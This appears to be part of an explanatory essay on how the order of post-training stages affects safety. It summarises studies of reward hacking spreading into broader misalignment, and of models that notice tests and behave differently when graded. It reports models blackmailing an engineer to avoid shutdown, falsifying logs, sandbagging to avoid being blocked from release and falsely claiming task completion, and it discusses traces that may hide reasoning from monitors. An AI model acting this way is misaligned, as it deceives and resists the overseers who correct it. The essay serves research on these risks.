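Reasoning and preference training need not compete within a specialist, because a mathematics teacher can learn from a checker alone and a writing teacher from a rubric. Developers may still have to choose an order for other stages of a specialist's training. For example, NVIDIA trained Ultra's software engineering teacher first with SFT, then with RL on single steps of a task, and finally with RL on whole tasks.

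A specialist's starting checkpoint can also affect the order of its training. The teachers for Nemotron 3.5 Super all branch from a checkpoint that had gone through 120 steps of RL. If that RL included chat prompts, as Ultra's did, the reasoning specialists had preference training before their specialized reasoning training. Any chat ability they lost would matter little as long as another teacher covered chat.

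Labs differ in what they do after merging their specialists. DeepSeek-V4 has no further RL stage, while Nemotron-Cascade 2 continues with preference training and then more reasoning RL. DeepSeek-V3.2 merges its specialists through SFT on their examples, then runs thousands of steps of mixed RL. Xiaomi tries to avoid a separate RL stage after the merge by adding the outcome reward to the distillation signal, so that both train the student at once.

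*Sequential Beats Joint* (September 2026) found that distillation followed by RL worked better than combining the two, which is evidence against that last choice. A possible reason is that the two training signals can conflict. A teacher may penalise an unusual step that leads to the right answer, while the outcome reward encourages it. Training on one signal at a time avoids this conflict, but RL can then undo some of what the student has just learned from the teacher.

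The result supports leaving room for RL after a merge. A lab could finish by rewarding the model with a preference judge, as R1's developers did, or with checkers, at the risk of losing some chat quality. It could also mix the two, as DeepSeek did for V3.2. The result doesn't show which reward is best, because all three options run distillation first.

The newest recipes differ in whether and when they merge models. Nemotron 3.5 Super runs RL before the merge, and the only phase after it is for the model's multi-token prediction component. Lightning, a smaller model in the same family, has no merge. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering work, merges four specialists directly after SFT.

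## Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment: whether late preference training corrects behaviour

The order of training may affect safety as well as benchmark scores. Labs use preference training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, admit mistakes and stay within its permissions. Reasoning RL can teach the opposite when a faulty checker rewards cheating. Anthropic tested whether later preference training corrects this behaviour. It did in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained in some agent tasks.

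### The safety case for each order

One argument against leaving preference training until last is that a long reasoning stage may set the model's goals first. Thousands of updates reward whatever passes the checker, so the model could learn the general aim of scoring well. Because good behaviour scores well during preference training, the model could then behave well without giving up that aim, and its conduct would depend on whether it expected to be graded. The argument assumes that the model can reason about its own training, so it applies less to small open models than to the strongest ones.

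Late preference training may also make the reasoning trace less informative. By that stage the model uses its trace to work through problems. Rewarding harmless-looking answers might teach it to write harmless-looking traces too, even if no grader reads the traces. Misbehaviour would then be harder to detect by monitoring them.

If preference training comes first, the last updates come from task rewards, which may erode what the model has learned about acceptable behaviour, especially if some tasks reward cheating. Early harmlessness training might also make the reasoning trace less reliable, because the model would learn to reason after it had already learned to look harmless. That is a reason to let it learn to reason freely and add preferences later. The counterargument is that a well-behaved model can still explore freely during reasoning RL, provided nothing in that stage scores the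 trace.

One compromise is to do preference training both before and after reasoning training. Reasoning RL then starts from a well-behaved model, and the final stage is meant to repair any damage from RL. DeepSeek-R1's recipe is a weak version of this, since it begins with SFT on conversational examples and ends with preference rewards. The compromise still puts the reasoning trace at risk, because the final stage puts pressure on the answers of a model that already reasons. It also depends on late preference training being able to correct the behaviour that needs repair.

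### What Anthropic found

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described their experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow kind of training to unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example, in which researchers train a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then also lies about facts and gives dangerous advice on subjects unrelated to code.

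Anthropic tested whether reward hacking in production RL environments led to the same spread of bad behaviour. Its models wrote a reasoning trace before each answer, and the team removed the trace before grading. The tests included chat questions, agent scenarios and realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Models that had learned to cheat on their tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. Anthropic's team then applied RLHF safety training with chat-style prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment to zero on the chat tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agent tests. If a model had misbehaved in 20% of agent tasks before the safety training, it would still have misbehaved in up to 14% afterwards. A lab that tested only chat would have concluded that the training had removed the misalignment.

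The 70% is the worst result from several tests. It was measured in models that had already learned to cheat, so it doesn't show how often ordinary reasoning RL produces such a model. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) point out in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that Anthropic used closed models and reported few training details, which makes the result hard to reproduce or extend to other models.

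A separate experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports the link between cheating and wider misbehaviour. Misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, but did not rise in runs where they never learned to. Long task training may therefore be less dangerous in itself than task training with rewards that a model can exploit.

### Why chat training can miss agent tasks

If every RLHF prompt is a chat message, training does not directly constrain what the model does when it has a terminal and a list of files. The model can raise its reward by behaving better in general or only in conversations that resemble the training prompts, and a chat test can't distinguish between the two.

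Dubiński and colleagues tested this with SFT on GPT-4o, using insecure code as the bad data and ordinary helpful chat as the good data. They trained some models on both at once, and others on the code first and then on 10,000 chat examples. They then asked the models open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. In a second version of the test, they used a system prompt to request answers written as Python strings, which resembled the insecure code examples.

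| Training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

All three models pass the plain test, but a problem remains in the Python format. It is far smaller when the good data comes last. This is evidence for late safety training and a reason for caution about mixed training, even though mixing protected mathematics in the Jais 3 test. A mixture keeps reinforcing the bad behaviour on code while it reinforces the good behaviour in chat, so the model can learn to do each in its own context. The comparison is not exact, because the amounts of good and bad data differed between the two methods.

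The good data here contained only chat, yet it removed nearly all the misbehaviour in the Python format, so chat training can correct behaviour outside chat. Anthropic's models may have been harder to correct because they learned to cheat through RL, or because an agent task differs from a chat question much more than a formatting instruction does. Dubiński and colleagues did not test RL, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

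### More varied safety training

Eshuijs and colleagues list more diverse safety training among the remedies that worked in Anthropic's experiment. A later Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), shows how safety training can be made more diverse. The researchers investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, whether the behaviour had spread from the training of other abilities, or whether safety training had failed to address it.

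The researchers concluded that a gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible, since nearly all of it had used chat without tools. When they added tool definitions to the same prompts and varied the system prompts, misbehaviour in the agent dilemmas fell substantially. The requests had not changed, and the tools were of no use for them. This small change to the prompts' appearance was evidently enough to carry the training into a new setting.

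Kutasov and colleagues generated dilemmas much like those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in them, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of 85 million tokens. A set of just 3 million tokens did equally well, although it contained only chats in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice.

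Coverage depends on more than whether the training data includes an example of each situation. The advice chats contained no agent tasks but still improved behaviour in them, probably because they taught reasons that apply to both. The choice of examples could also explain why chat training failed in Anthropic's 2025 experiment and succeeded here, but the earlier team was trying to undo misbehaviour that RL had rewarded, while Kutasov and colleagues were filling a gap in training.

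The 2025 experiment shows that a late preference stage can leave serious misbehaviour in place. The safety training used chat prompts and lacked agent tasks, and moving the same prompts to an earlier stage would not have added those tasks. The reported remedies changed the content of the safety training, so they are evidence that the range of tasks it covers matters. They don't show how much the position of the stage matters once that coverage is good.

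### Permission to cheat during task training

Anthropic also tried to prevent the misbehaviour from spreading. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt says that reward hacking is acceptable in this task. The model may still learn to cheat, but cheating is now consistent with being a good assistant, so training is less likely to make the model worse in other ways. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models with such prompts scored about as well as models that had never learned to hack.

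The prompt can become a trigger for bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they put the same prompt before unrelated questions, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned. The figure was 21.6% when a different model had written the training answers. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on full reasoning traces and 6.3% when they removed the reasoning from the same examples. Anthropic's RL uses the model's own responses and includes reasoning. Both features reduced the problem in these tests, but neither eliminated it.

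The timing of the permission also seems to matter. *Shallow Beliefs* used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief when asked and defended it in debate, but the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. A belief that a model can state may have little effect on what it learns from thousands of rewards, whereas a prompt is present at every step of RL. If this holds for other values, those taught in early preference training will need to be reinforced during the reasoning stage.

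### OpenAI's o3 before and after alignment training

The OpenAI post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) followed up earlier work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. It examined part of the reasoning and capabilities RL of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. During that run, the share of traces containing a statement that the model might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on a set of alignment tests.

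The run shows that task RL can teach a model to think about its graders without any alignment tests in the training data. Reasoning about oversight also grew in a test where trace length stayed roughly constant, so longer traces do not explain the increase. Because the run took place before any training focused on safety or alignment, it cannot show that task RL erodes preferences a model has already learned.

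OpenAI uses the term metagaming for all reasoning about grading or oversight that the task itself does not mention. It covers more than awareness of a test, because a model may also wonder whether a monitor would notice a broken rule during real use. OpenAI compared a late checkpoint from the RL run with the released o3, which had been through alignment training in between:

| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
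|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to hide values over a limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Scoring badly on purpose to avoid being blocked from release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Late alignment training almost eliminated misbehaviour in the log test, but deliberate underperformance became more common. Anthropic's results were similarly good in some situations and poor in others. OpenAI does not say how closely each test resembled its alignment training, so the table is not enough to confirm that coverage was the reason. The released model may also differ from the checkpoint in ways unrelated to alignment training.

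Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI found no misaligned behaviour when it ran two of Anthropic's misalignment tests on o3 during this RL run. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare during training. This fits the finding in *Shallow Beliefs* that misalignment spreads only once a model learns to hack, and it weakens the argument that a long reasoning stage will by itself leave a model with bad goals. But a model that thinks about its graders is better prepared to exploit them, and may also behave well only when it expects to be watched.

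### Evaluation awareness after preference training

Olmo 3 went through reasoning RL after preference training. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) used the published checkpoints to measure how often the 32B reasoning model's traces mention that it may be under test. They gave each checkpoint 444 harmful or adversarial prompts, eight times each, and had a language model judge the traces.

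At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of traces mentioned a test. The rate was much higher during SFT, dropped sharply after DPO, and rose again during reasoning RL. Between RL steps 50 and 2,300, it grew by about half on average across five sets of prompts and at least doubled on the most realistic set. Evaluation awareness rose during task RL in both Olmo and o3, although only Olmo had had preference training first.

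The increase after SFT probably comes from the data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT responses, and 21% of those to safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data mentioned a test. The decrease after DPO is harder to explain, because 8% of the preferred responses mentioned a test and only 1.6% of the rejected ones did, which should have made such remarks more common. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned mostly from the many preferred responses that didn't mention a test. However, they analysed the data for the 7B model and took their measurements on a 32B one.

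These remarks can make a model look safer than it is. In the earlier study that Bharadwaj and Kirk build on, 3% to 6% of responses mentioned a test, and refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common among those responses. At the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point (6% of 18). A longer RL stage could increase the distortion.

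### Guardrails before completion rate

The practitioners' guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a web agent with SFT, then DPO, then GSPO, a method related to GRPO that works on whole responses. The DPO stage uses judgements about guardrails, and the RL stage uses live browser sessions. A practical argument for this order is that an agent needs politeness and guardrails before RL can balance them against its completion rate.

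The argument works only if the RL reward also rewards the guardrail behaviour. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. In three of four rollouts it deletes files immediately and completes the task, and in the fourth it stops to ask which files matter. If the reward counts only completed tasks, GRPO gives the three hasty rollouts an advantage of +0.58 and the cautious one −1.73. Early DPO makes the agent more likely to ask at the start of RL, but training on each group like this makes it less likely to ask.

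A proper test would run the same preference and task stages in both orders and compare guardrail violations at equal completion rates. No such test seems to have been published. The closest is *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), which covers both orders but uses DPO for both stages. Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on simulated agent tasks, most of them legitimate requests that a careless agent could carry out dangerously. Language models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.

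Before this training, all four models did badly on safety, although their developers had already given them safety training. They usually acted at the first opportunity without gathering information, which is more evidence that ordinary safety training may not carry over to agent work. Plaut then trained them for safety, followed by helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

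$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety after both stages} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}{\text{safety after safety training only} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}$$

Plaut reports an average persistence of 84%. Illustrative scores of 2.4 after safety training only, 0.9 after helpfulness training only and 2.16 after both would give that figure. In this experiment the earlier stage influenced the final model more than the later one, contrary to the usual expectation. The models also stayed less helpful than those trained on helpfulness alone. Across all the training plans, safer models were less helpful. Training on both goals at once produced only another compromise, even though the data included attempts that scored well on both.

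The method may explain part of the persistence, because Plaut used the safety-trained model as the DPO reference in the second stage. Much reasoning RL uses a weak KL penalty or none, so the 84% figure is a poor estimate of how much would survive a long reasoning stage.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that early improvements in alignment lasted through RL and that alignment kept improving. But Anthropic's RL includes environments intended to teach good behaviour, so the result is evidence for continuing safety training through the reasoning stage and weaker evidence about RL on task rewards alone.

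### How an early safety stage can restrict cheating

The narrower exploration that Meta wanted to avoid may be useful for safety, because RL cannot reward a harmful strategy that the model never tries. Eshuijs and colleagues found signs of this protection when they applied GRPO to 11 chat-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Another model played the users and provided the reward. Half the users preferred short-sighted answers, such as encouragement to take up smoking to stay thin.

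Training on the model's own responses preserved some of its earlier caution, while training on responses from elsewhere bypassed it. The protection also varied with the task. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when playing a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but exploited users more when giving general advice to people considering something harmful (+0.81). The reward came from simulated satisfaction, so the experiment resembles preference training with a bad judge more than reasoning RL with a checker.

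A low probability of cheating protects a model less as training gets longer. Each of these runs had 3,000 rollouts (300 steps of ten), so a model that tries a harmful strategy once in 1,000 responses would try it about three times. In a run of 1,000 steps with 512 rollouts each, it would try it about 512 times, and training would reinforce any attempts that earned a high reward. Early safety training can therefore delay the discovery of an exploit, but in a long reasoning stage the lab still has to fix the checker.

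### Output training and the reasoning trace

A grader that sees only the final answer still influences the reasoning trace, because GRPO gives both the same advantage. Suppose some of a model's traces mention that it may be being tested, and in a quarter of those cases the answer mentions it too. If a preference judge gives such answers 0 and all others 1, traces that mention a test get an average reward of 0.75, while the rest get 1. Training therefore makes such mentions rarer in the traces. Because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, a model that learns to avoid a phrase in its answers may also avoid it in its reasoning.

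Neither effect requires the model to intend to hide anything, but the result could still be a model that responds to signs of a test without mentioning them. OpenAI raises this possibility for the log test, where o3's metagaming nearly disappeared. It says it cannot yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about grading. Olmo's drop after DPO leaves the same question open, although this was not output-only training, because the training examples included the traces.

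Labs differ in how much pressure they put on the reasoning trace. Anthropic did not show the traces to its graders in the 2025 experiment, whereas DeepSeek's safety reward model scored R1's traces directly, which gave R1 an incentive to write harmless-looking reasoning. A lab that trains preferences first and then uses only a checker avoids most of this pressure once the model has learned to reason, but it gives up the chance to correct what the model learned from reasoning RL. OpenAI considers training directly against metagaming risky because the model might get better at avoiding detection. While traces remain readable, it is using the remarks that models still write in them to check new detection methods.
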